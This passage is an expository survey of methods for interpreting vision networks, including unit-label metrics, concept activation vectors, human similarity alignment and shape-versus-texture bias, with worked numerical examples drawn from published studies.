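Forced-choice accuracy measures how easily people see what a unit's images have in common, whether that is a colour or an object. A unit that responds to yellow and a unit that responds to trams can both score 95%. The following invented example compares two layers of ten units each.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units for one colour | 10, with 90% accuracy | 0 |
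| Units for one object | 0 | 6, with 95% accuracy |
| Units for several unrelated things | 0 | 4, with 60% accuracy |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 81% |

The share of units that respond to objects rises from zero to 60%, yet average accuracy falls by nine points. If the four mixed units scored 82.5% instead, the average would stay at 90%.

In layer4 of ResNet-50, people find clear patterns in combinations of units but have more trouble with the units themselves, as one would expect if several patterns share a unit. This is consistent with the rotation test, in which single units matched more concepts than random mixtures did, because the combinations in layer4 were not random.

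Changes during training also show that units can score highly without detecting objects. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and calculated the automatic score after each pass through the training images. The score was above chance even before training, when the units' preferred images suggest that they depended heavily on colour. After one pass, the average score had jumped to about 0.93, mostly because of the later layers. It then declined for the rest of training, while the network became better at recognising objects. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

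A study could ask participants after each choice whether they had relied on a colour, texture, part, object or scene. Researchers could then compare accuracy within each category across layers to see whether object units become easier to recognise or only more common.

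## Testing a label on all images, not only the strongest

Most label checks show raters only the images that activate a unit most strongly. If a collection has 50,000 images, a check of 15 covers 0.03% of them. Raters therefore cannot notice that a unit ignores most instances of the concept, or that it responds more weakly to other things. The votes on AlexNet's layers and the ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels both have this limitation.

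### A "dog" unit that responds to only a few breeds

Suppose a unit labelled "dog" responds almost only to spaniels, and we count it as active on the 500 images, out of 50,000, that produce its strongest responses. All 500 show animals, 475 show dogs and 450 show spaniels.

| Label | Images that show it | Share of active images that show it | Share of its images that activate the unit | IoU | Correlation |
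|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 500 | 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 6,000 | 95% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Animal | 20,000 | 100% | 2.5% | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Raters who see only images that strongly activate a unit measure the share of those images that show the concept. They would prefer "animal" to "dog" and "dog" to "spaniel", even for a unit best described as "spaniel".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls this share recall. The paper treats a label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, so recall is the share of active images that the label predicts. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. By these definitions, the usual check measures only recall. The label "dog" has a recall of 95% and a precision of 8%.

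Other papers swap precision and recall because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines precision as the share of active images that show the concept, as the 2014 naming study did. The 2025 paper cites that study as an example of precision in one passage and of recall in another. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking their formulas rather than their names.

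A unit can also fail in the opposite way. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a concept appears in 0.1% of images and the unit is active on 5%. The unit responds to 90% of the images that show the concept, but only 1.8% of the images that activate it show the concept. Its accuracy, the share of images that either show the concept and activate the unit or do neither, is still 95%. An unrelated unit that was active equally often would also score 95%, because most images neither show the concept nor activate the unit.

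### Scores that fall when the label gets worse

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two tests for any score of this kind. One removes a random half of the correct concept labels, making the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels to images that should not have them, making it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Of the 18 scores tested, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

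Recall fails because it does not penalise a label for being too broad. AUC also fails. It is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it. Suppose a unit is equally active on all 50 images that show a concept and silent on the other 49,950. AUC and correlation are both 1. Erasing the label from 25 of the 50 images lowers correlation to 0.71 but AUC only to 0.9998, because those 25 are a tiny part of all the images without the label. The paper classes the forced-choice task of Zimmermann and colleagues as closely related to AUC, although participants in that task see no label.

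Network Dissection's IoU passes both tests, since it counts every labelled instance that the unit misses. However, it leaves out all responses below the unit's top 0.5%. A unit that responds most strongly to dogs and half as strongly to car wheels may therefore appear to detect only dogs.

A label's score will be too high if the same images are used to choose and test the label, because the best of many candidates usually owes some of its score to chance. Yan and colleagues derive a margin of error that accounts for this. For the best of the 1,197 concepts in Network Dissection's dictionary, their formula gives a margin about 1.7 times as wide as for a single label chosen in advance. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends testing the label on a separate set of images.

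### Do "object detectors" deserve the name?

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several measures of selectivity, mainly on AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Two of them had supported earlier claims that networks contain highly selective units. One is precision as the 2014 study defined it. The other is class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018:

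CCMAS = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average response to the object class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all other classes.

Both measures can be high for a unit that misses most of its class. If a class has 1,300 images and supplies all 60 of a unit's top images, precision is 100%, but those 60 are less than 5% of the class. For CCMAS, suppose a unit's activation is 100 for five of a class's 50 images and 0 for the other 45. Its average for the class is 10. If its average for the other classes is 1, CCMAS is 9/11 = 0.82.

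The paper concludes that precision and CCMAS give misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Even the most selective units failed to respond to many images of their object, responded to many images of other things, or both.

Defenders of unit labels can point out that Network Dissection calls a unit a detector if its IoU passes a low threshold, which does not imply that the unit finds every instance. Several units can also cover one concept between them. ImageNet-CNN had fifteen dog units, for example, and each could cover a few breeds. Some apparent errors may come from the test, because ImageNet gives each photograph one main label. If a photograph of a dog on a sofa is labelled "sofa", a dog unit's response to it counts as a mistake. Similarly, a wheel unit looks unselective because wheels occur in many classes.

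Both sides can be right about the airplane unit in VGG-16. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% makes it very informative for a single unit. But if its error rate were the same for airplanes and other images, then in a set of 50,000 images with 100 airplanes, it would pick out about 86 of the airplanes and about 7,200 images of other things. Only about 1% of the images it picked would show an airplane. The criticism therefore applies more to the word "detector" than to the claim that such units carry information about objects.

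### Correlation over the whole image set

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, propose a human test that covers a unit's full range of responses. This is the final version of the study that earlier supplied the 13% error rate for workers on Mechanical Turk. Raters judge whether a concept is present in each image, and the score is the correlation between their judgements and the unit's responses:

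ρ = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

In this formula, aᵢ is the unit's response to image i, averaged over its activation map if it has one, and cᵢ is the presence of the concept in that image, from 0 to 1. μₐ and μ_c are their averages over all n images, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. The correlation is high when the unit responds more than usual to images with the concept and less than usual to the rest. It falls when the unit misses instances of the concept or responds to other things.

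Testing a label on all 50,000 images is expensive. Having a worker judge 15 images costs six cents, including fees, so three judgements of each image cost $600 per label. A random sample is much cheaper but often misses rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none of them, in which case the correlation cannot be calculated.

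Oikarinen and colleagues therefore choose images that are likely to affect the result. An image matters most when both the unit's response and the presence of the concept are far from their averages, so the ideal sampling probability is proportional to the product of these two distances:

q*(xᵢ) ∝ |āᵢ × c̄ᵢ|

where the bars mark the distances from the average. Since nobody knows the true cᵢ in advance, SigLIP, a program that estimates how well a text fits an image, supplies a guess. The researchers draw 80% of the sample according to this guess and 20% at random from the whole collection.

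They then correct for the uneven sampling. An image that was 100 times as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts one hundredth as much. The random 20% also limits how much SigLIP's mistakes can distort the result. Every image keeps at least a fifth of its normal chance of selection, so none can count for more than five times its normal weight.

This method needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. Combining the raters' votes by Bayes' rule cuts the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. Together, the two techniques lowered the estimated cost of testing 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160, which covers 180 images per label and three raters per image.

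### Rater errors and rare concepts

Small error rates are also a bigger problem when a concept is rare. Suppose again that a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and that each rater errs 13% of the time. One rater will accept about 44 of the 50, but will also wrongly accept about 6,500 of the other 49,950. With three raters and a majority vote, at least two have to make the same mistake. The probability of that is 3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³ = 4.6%, which still gives about 2,300 false positives.

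The final version of the study estimates a considerably higher error rate, about 23%. The last column below shows the correlation raters would produce for a perfectly labelled unit, one that is equally active on those 50 images and inactive on all others.

| Error rate | Raters per image (majority vote) | True positives, of 50 | False positives | Measured correlation (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
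| 13% | 1 | 44 | 6,494 | 0.07 |
| 13% | 3 | 48 | 2,313 | 0.14 |
| 13% | 9 | 50 | 148 | 0.50 |
| 23% | 1 | 39 | 11,489 | 0.04 |
| 23% | 3 | 43 | 6,712 | 0.07 |
| 23% | 9 | 48 | 1,747 | 0.16 |

The table probably exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that every image is equally easy to misjudge, and few people would mistake a bus for a lizard. The raters also agreed more than this assumption allows. In the study's trial run, nine workers per image reached a Fleiss's kappa (an extension of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters) of 0.395. If every answer had the same independent 23% chance of being wrong, two raters would agree on 65% of images and kappa could not exceed 0.29. Some images, or one of the two kinds of mistake, must therefore account for a large share of the errors.

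The higher error rate also weakens an earlier calculation. With 13% error, it closely reproduced the human consistency of AlexNet's first four layers, but with 23% it would predict values 8 to 14 points too low for all five layers. The calculation holds only if the AlexNet raters were more accurate than the raters in the new study.

Bayes' rule reduces the effect of raters' mistakes by accounting for how likely the concept was before anyone voted. Suppose that this prior probability is 5% and raters err 23% of the time. If all three raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is 66%. If two say yes and one says no, it is only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Oikarinen and colleagues use either the same prior for every image or SigLIP's estimate for each image. If SigLIP's estimate is 90%, two yes votes and one no raise the probability to 97%.

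Better raters would help too. In the main study, agreement between raters (kappa) was only 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten units in the trial run, kappa was 0.77. Careless or confused workers evidently cause much of the disagreement, though some labels were impossible to judge, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one labelling program had produced.

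### Five sources of labels

The main study compared labels from five automatic methods for 100 units in a late layer of each network. DnD and MAIA use language models to write their labels. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect select the concept that best fits a unit's responses. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, but here it could use only one concept per unit. The table gives the average correlation for each method.

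| Method | ResNet-50, same prior for all images | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, same prior for all images | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only it, of the five methods, fits the whole range of responses. But the version they tested uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so a SigLIP prior may favour it. With the same prior for all images, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant in either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43).

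The language-model methods did no better than the simpler ones, partly because they describe the strongest responses too specifically. Raters who saw only top-activating images had earlier given DnD's labels an average of 4.15 out of 5. Evidently, a label can fit those images well and still predict little about responses to the others.

All the correlations are low, partly because many units respond to several things. One unit in ResNet-50, for example, is active for both trains and invertebrates. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for only 4% of the variation in a unit's responses. In an automatic version of the test, which used SigLIP instead of raters, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 on ResNet-50 with one concept per unit and 0.38 with an average of 4.7 concepts.

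The distribution of a unit's responses also limits the score. If the responses follow a bell curve and the 50 images with the concept produce the 50 strongest, the label fits the top of the ranking perfectly. The correlation would still be only 0.11, because the concept does not explain the variation among the other 49,950 images. For a concept in 10% of images, the maximum would be 0.58. Units that barely respond to most images can score much higher. Several units in ViT-B/16 exceeded 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats.

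### What this leaves open about depth

Oikarinen and colleagues tested only late layers, because of limited time and money, so their results do not show whether labels fit late units better than early ones. They suspect that methods based on Network Dissection would do better in lower layers, where Broden's concepts fit better. The closest test of early layers is Network Dissection, which computes IoU over all labelled images at every depth. However, its dictionary lacks words for many early patterns.

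Repeating the human test in early layers would require raters to judge how much of each image shows the concept, or to mark where it is. Almost every photograph contains an edge, and many contain some blue, so a yes or no answer about the whole image would reveal little about a unit that responds to either.

SigLIP may also be poor at recognising low-level concepts, such as an edge at a particular angle. If so, a study of conv1 would lose most of the benefit of guided sampling. In simulations, guided sampling reduced the average error from 0.677 to 0.089 for units whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, but only from 0.271 to 0.268 for units where SigLIP did little better than guessing.

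Even then, the layers' scores would be hard to compare, because early concepts tend to be more common. If a colour appears in 10,000 of 50,000 images and a single rater errs 13% of the time, a perfect label would have a measured correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.07 for the object in 50 images. Without a correction for rater error, early units would seem to have much better labels than late ones even if all the labels were equally good. A fair comparison would match concepts from different layers by how often they occur and give each unit's correlation as a share of the highest value its responses allow.

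## Comparing whole layers with human concepts and similarity judgements

As the rotation test showed, a layer can hold information about concepts that few of its individual units match. Researchers can examine a whole layer in two ways. One is to look for a combination of units that separates images with a concept from images without it. The other is to check whether images that people judge similar also produce similar activations in the layer.

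### How to find a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by choosing example images. The procedure for one layer has four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random images. In some cases 30 images of a concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and write out the layer's activations for each image as one long list of numbers. For AlexNet's conv5, the list has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 entries.
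3. Train a linear classifier on the lists. It gives every entry a weight, adds up the weighted entries and answers "striped" if the sum exceeds a threshold.
4. Test the classifier on images that it did not see in training.

The list of weights is the concept direction, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector. Moving an image's activations in this direction is the shortest route to the "striped" side of the threshold.

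A late layer might have one unit for fire engines, one for tomatoes and one for postboxes. No unit responds to red things in general, so none would match the label "red". But the sum of their responses is high for all these objects and low for cucumbers, so a classifier could use it to detect red. A weakness of this method is that the classifier may have found a few typically red objects instead of the colour. In this example, the sum would be low for a red jumper. Testing the classifier on things that come in many colours, such as jumpers and cars, would reveal the mistake.

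### Colour stays readable, and objects become readable

Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to GoogLeNet and a successor, Inception V3, using images from Broden, other labelled collections and a search engine. Their chart of classifier accuracy by layer shows that accuracy rises towards the later layers for objects and other more abstract concepts, but is high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours.

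The first pattern fits the layered picture, but the second qualifies it because no other concept replaces colour. In the AlexNet study, people described far fewer units as colours in conv5 than in conv1. The two results come from different networks, so they are not directly comparable. But together they suggest that a concept can remain readable from a layer after most individual units have stopped showing it. A drop in the number of colour units is therefore not evidence that late layers have lost colour information.

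The rise for objects means that a weighted sum can extract information about them more easily from later layers, not that those layers contain more of it. Each layer works only on the output of the one before, so it cannot add information about the image. In conv1, a dog on the left of a photograph activates different positions from a dog on the right, and no fixed set of weights works well for both. Later layers respond more similarly to the two photographs, so part of the rise reflects growing tolerance to position, one of the other senses of "abstract". Kim and colleagues describe their accuracies as only a lower bound on what a layer has learned, and a more flexible classifier might detect objects in earlier layers.

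### A readable concept may not be one the network uses

To find out whether a concept affects the network's answers, Kim and colleagues calculate what happens to the score for a class when an image's activations move a tiny step in the concept direction:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the layer's activations, h(a) is the resulting class score and v is the concept direction. The gradient ∇h(a) is how fast the class score changes with each activation. If S is positive, more of the concept raises the class score. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of a class's images with a positive S. If S for "striped" is positive in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

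A meaningless direction can also score highly by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with new random images each time, and drop the concept if its average score does not differ significantly from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored highly in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" tested its method on networks trained on photographs with captions, some of which named the wrong object. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. In the ordinary networks, "striped" already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while a concept based on people's race influenced the score for ping-pong balls more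 strongly near the output. This order matches the prediction that later layers represent more abstract concepts, but two examples are too few to establish a rule.

### How simple features reach the last layers

Many networks since 2015, including ResNet-50, have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

y = x + F(x)

F stands for the block's own layers. If F(x) contributes nothing along the direction for a colour, that colour passes through the block unchanged.

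*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) traces how the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex of a network's 10,000 features develop across its layers. Once the network has computed a simple feature, the residual connections carry it to later layers with little change. Complex features build up gradually, as each block adds to what the residual connection carries. They also appear later in training than simple features.

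Residual connections cannot explain Kim and colleagues' result, however, because neither GoogLeNet nor Inception V3 has any. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) also found that colour persists without them. It trained networks to identify several features of an image at once, including colour and shape. In the networks without residual connections, colour dominated the final pooling layer strongly and the penultimate layer less strongly. The ResNets tended to favour shape, although they too learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. The paper suggests that residual connections may favour features that extend over a larger area. Because every network was trained to identify colour, the experiment does not show how much colour information would remain in a network trained only to identify objects.

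### Controls for width, random concepts and training

Accuracies from different layers are hard to compare because the layers have different numbers of activations. In AlexNet, conv1 has 290,400 and fc7 has 4,096. With this many activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate 60 training images perfectly, even if their labels are random. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on new images, but it still depends on the number of activations, because a larger set contains more useful patterns and more accidental ones. A study can control for this by reducing every layer to the same number of values, for example by taking 1,000 random combinations of its activations, and by using the same images throughout.

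A classifier trained to separate two sets of random images provides a baseline. Its accuracy on new images should be close to 50% in every layer, and a higher value points to an error in the procedure. The concept images should also come from the same source as the random images. Pictures from a search engine often have white backgrounds, so a classifier might learn "white background" instead of "dumbbell". Repeating the training with new random images would not expose this problem, because the concept images stay the same.

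Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of the accuracy is due to learning. The average redness of an image is a weighted sum of its pixel values, so a linear classifier can compute it from the raw pixels, and filters with random weights would probably preserve much of it. High accuracy for colour in a trained network may therefore have little to do with training. The gap between the trained and untrained networks should be much larger for objects, and the size of that gap in each layer would be more informative than the accuracy itself. Kim and colleagues' curves come only from trained networks.

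### Comparing similarities, with four images

Concept directions reveal only concepts that somebody thought of testing, but representational similarity analysis needs no list of concepts. People judge how alike each pair of images in a set is, which gives a table, or matrix, of similarities. Researchers compute a second matrix from the layer's activations for the same images, often using the dot product, which multiplies two images' activations unit by unit and adds up the results. The correlation between the two matrices shows how closely the layer's similarities match people's judgements.

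The following invented example uses four images, which form six pairs. It compares people's similarity judgements with the similarities computed from a group of units that respond to colour, a group that responds to kinds of object, and a layer that contains both groups. The dot product adds the contributions of all units, so the layer's similarities lie between those of its two groups. In this example, they are the average of the two.

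| Pair | People | Colour units | Object units | Layer with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue bus | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Red car, tomato | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Red car, cucumber | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Blue bus, tomato | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Blue bus, cucumber | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Tomato, cucumber | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with people | – | −0.06 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

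The correlation for the object units is based on how far each entry is from its column's average. Multiplying the two differences for each pair of images and adding up the products gives 0.45. The squared differences add up to 0.64 for people and 0.335 for the object units, so the correlation is 0.45 / √(0.64 × 0.335) = 0.97.

The whole layer scores 0.54, although the object units in it score 0.97. A moderate correlation can therefore mean either that a layer lacks the information people rely on or that it contains it along with much other information. Giving the object units more weight would raise the correlation without adding any information.

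### Odd-one-out judgements

People find it hard to rate similarity on a scale, and two people may use the same scale differently. The odd-one-out task avoids both problems, because people only have to pick the least similar of three images. For a layer, a program finds the most similar pair and treats the remaining image as the odd one out.

In the example, people group the red car with the blue bus and choose the tomato as the odd one out. The colour units group the car with the tomato, which leaves the bus as the odd one out. The object units match people's choices on all four possible triplets, the colour units on none, and the whole layer on two.

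*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million such choices, made by 5,301 workers about images from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Random guessing matches people's choices 33.3% of the time. No method can match every choice, because people disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. The researchers who collected the choices had 25 people judge each of 1,000 triplets, and estimated from the answers that no method could exceed 67.2%. AlexNet reached 50.5%, about halfway between guessing and this limit.

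In the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined layer by layer, the top layers agreed with people better than earlier ones. One would expect this because each image shows a nameable object, and the three images in a triplet always show different kinds. Colours and edges alone are unlikely to explain why people group a dog with a cat and leave out a candelabra. A layer that registers only those features might do well if all three images showed cats and differed in colour.

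### VGG-16, block by block

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied what the network's and people's choices are based on as well as how often they agree. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the penultimate layer of VGG-16, using 24,102 images of the THINGS objects. They then used a program to describe each image by scores on dimensions such as "round", "green" or "food-related", from which the choices could be predicted. No score can be negative and most are close to zero, so each image has only a few high scores. The program found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, the latter from 4.7 million human choices.

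Two experts classified each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what kind of thing the image shows), mixed or unclear, based on the images that scored highest on it. They didn't know whether a dimension came from people or from a network. They agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater decided the rest. Cohen's kappa would be 0.76 if the experts had used all four categories equally often, and lower if one category dominated.

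Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while those from the network's penultimate layer were more often visual or mixed. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis for three earlier stages of VGG-16 (convolutional blocks 1, 3 and 5). The bias towards visual dimensions was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the penultimate layer. The penultimate layer also had the largest share of semantic dimensions and matched human similarities best, with a correlation of 0.55 between its similarity matrix and the human one.

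This is probably the most direct support for the layered picture from whole layers, since human judges rated several depths of one network by the same method. But two features of the method favour the later layers. Mahner and colleagues averaged each activation map in the convolutional blocks over all its positions. The averages record how much of a colour or edge an image contains but not how the edges are arranged, so they discard most information about shape. The later layers also supply more values, with 64 from block 1 after averaging, 256 from block 3 and 512 from block 5, compared with 4,096 from the penultimate layer. A study could separate these effects from depth by applying the same averaging to an untrained VGG-16 and using an equal number of values from each layer.

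Like most checks of single units, the ratings are also based on only the highest-scoring images. One dimension from people and its counterpart from the network both seemed to be about animals, but some animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. An expert who sees only the top images could easily call such a dimension semantic.

The instructions told people to focus on the object, but this wording probably hardly affected their choices for these photographs. Mahner and colleagues gave 300 triplets to two groups, asking one to judge the objects and the other to judge the entire images. The two groups' choices agreed about as closely as choices within the object group.

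### Category labels match people as well

A layer may agree closely with people's similarity judgements only because both separate the same categories. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* compares people's similarity judgements with predictions from two simple models, one based on category labels and one on visual features. The judgements formed four main groups: humans, other animals, natural objects and manmade objects. The category model predicted them almost perfectly. The feature model separated living from non-living things and distinguished faces, but it did not reproduce the four groups.

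Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, also compared layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with human similarity judgements. People had arranged 92 images of objects so that similar ones were close together. The networks explained these judgements better than visual features did, but no better than category labels.

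Labels such as "animal" contain no information about how an animal looks. A layer could therefore match people's similarity judgements well by separating animals from tools, whatever visual evidence it uses. Finer comparisons, such as those among pictures of animals alone, help because all the pictures share the label "animal". The label can't predict which ones people will judge more similar, so any remaining agreement between the layer and people must come from something else.

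### Why the best layer varies

Intermediate layers sometimes match human behaviour better than the last layers do. *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (2016) compared networks with people who had to categorise photographs quickly, and found the best match at intermediate depth. Quick categorisation may rely on less processing than similarity judgements made without time pressure.

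Muttenthaler and colleagues cite several studies of perceptual similarity, in which people compare an image with distorted versions of itself. In these studies, intermediate layers of small networks matched people's judgements best. Judging which of two copies is blurrier requires fine detail, because both show the same object. A layer that responds almost identically to sharp and blurred images of a dog is useful for recognising dogs but not for judging blur.

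Concept size also matters. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for detectors of vehicle parts in VGG-16. At each position of pool4, the output of the fourth block, the network produces 512 numbers, one per unit. They grouped these lists into about 200 clusters for each type of vehicle and treated each cluster as a possible part detector. To check the clusters, people marked parts such as wheels, headlights and side windows with squares 100 pixels wide.

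Wang and colleagues chose pool4 because its patterns were closest in size to the marked parts, while those in pool3 were smaller and those in pool5 larger. The theoretical receptive fields follow the same order, at 44 pixels wide in pool3, 100 in pool4 and 212 in pool5. The squares used to mark the parts were also 100 pixels wide. If people had marked door handles with 40-pixel squares, pool3 would have been the natural choice. Pool4's match with these parts therefore reflects their size and is not evidence that pool4 is the network's "part layer".

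The study also supports looking beyond single units. For landmarks on cars, such as wheels and the corners of the windscreen, the best cluster reached an average precision of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the best single unit. (Average precision is 1 if a detector ranks every true location above every false one.) A classifier trained on labelled examples, which is in effect a concept direction, reached 0.58. The three methods ranked in the same order for bicycles and motorbikes.

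Finally, the result depends on whether researchers reweight a layer's features. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a linear transformation on odd-one-out choices about some objects and tested it on choices about other objects.

| Network | Agreement with people, original features | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.7% | 60.6% |

Before reweighting, AlexNet matches human judgements more often than CLIP, a far more capable model, but afterwards AlexNet is almost seven points behind. CLIP's features evidently contained the relevant information but weighted other information more heavily, like the mixed layer in the four-image example. Reweighting could also reverse the ranking of two layers in one network, so a study of layers should report agreement both before and after it.

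Reweighting can again give wider layers an advantage. The transformation is a square table of weights, so a layer of 64 units has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights and a layer of 4,096 units has nearly 17 million. Testing on new objects prevents the larger table from scoring higher through memorised choices, but the wider layer still has many more features to reweight.

Even between the last two layers, which one better matches human similarity judgements depends on the training objective. In networks trained with the standard classification objective, the final layer's category scores agreed with people's odd-one-out choices better than the penultimate layer did, but with other objectives the penultimate layer was often better.

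### A layer's position is not the network's depth

"Deeper" can refer to a later layer in one network or to a network with more layers. The progression from colour and texture to objects concerns later layers within a network. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the total number of layers has little effect on agreement with people. Three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, trained in the same way, reached 56.1%, 56.0% and 56.0% agreement after reweighting, although their accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.9% to 79.3%. In another three ResNets of the same depths, agreement fell from 53.7% to 50.7%. The training objective and training images affected agreement much more than the architecture did.

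Larger networks may match people better on other tasks. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked people to learn a hidden rule about THINGS images, for example that one of two cartoon dinosaurs likes only metallic gifts. Among the vision networks they tested, those with more weights tended to predict people's choices better (a rank correlation of 0.48). They suggest that learning a rule demands more than judging similarity. However, a network can have more weights because it is wider, not only because it is deeper. They also used only the final or penultimate layer of each network, so the result does not show the order in which concepts appear across layers.

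Layer numbers from different networks are not comparable, because the fortieth layer is near the end of a ResNet-50 but only about a quarter of the way through a ResNet-152. Comparing layers by relative position, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, is better but still assumes that networks of different depths spread their processing across layers in the same proportions.

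## Whether late layers represent objects or their textures

Researchers using several methods have found more units labelled as objects in late layers than in early ones. But the labels describe what people see in the images, and don't establish which property of those images a unit responds to. For example, a unit that raters call "dog" may respond to fur.

Automatic matching does not establish whether a unit represents dogs or only their fur. Fur covers most of a dog, so a fur unit's active region overlaps well with the region labelled "dog". Participants in forced-choice experiments can likewise choose the dog without noticing its fur.

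A texture is a pattern that looks much the same in every patch, such as fur or brickwork. Shape can mean the arrangement of a whole object (global shape) or a piece of contour, such as an ear or a snout (local shape). A "dog" unit could respond to texture, global shape or local shape.

### Images whose shape and texture disagree

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures, covering 16 categories. They combined these into 1,280 images using a style-transfer program, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another.

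People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When images combine one object's shape with another's texture, shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. This score omits answers that match neither, which can be numerous. In Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a ResNet-50 gave the texture answer for 48% of such images, the shape answer for 12% and neither for 40%. The AlexNet in that study had a shape bias of only 28%, so the score is not a fixed property of an architecture.

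Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs re-rendered in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Texture no longer helped identify the object, and the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture can evidently use shape, but learning to classify ordinary photographs hardly requires it.

### Silhouettes, figurines and outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object, for example a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first answer matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the rest. When they compared only the probabilities of the two labels, the texture label was more probable for 23 images and the shape label for 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

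Shape outweighed texture for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because an animal's outline changes with its pose while its coat stays the same, whereas a sofa can have almost any covering.

They also tested photographs of 20 glass figurines and 40 outline drawings, all of which people recognised easily. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 gave a correct first answer for any of them. "Envelope" was VGG-19's first or second answer for 14 of the outlines, probably because thin black lines on white look like writing on an envelope. These failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the networks had learned from ordinary photographs. A network that uses shape in photographs may still fail on such unfamiliar images.

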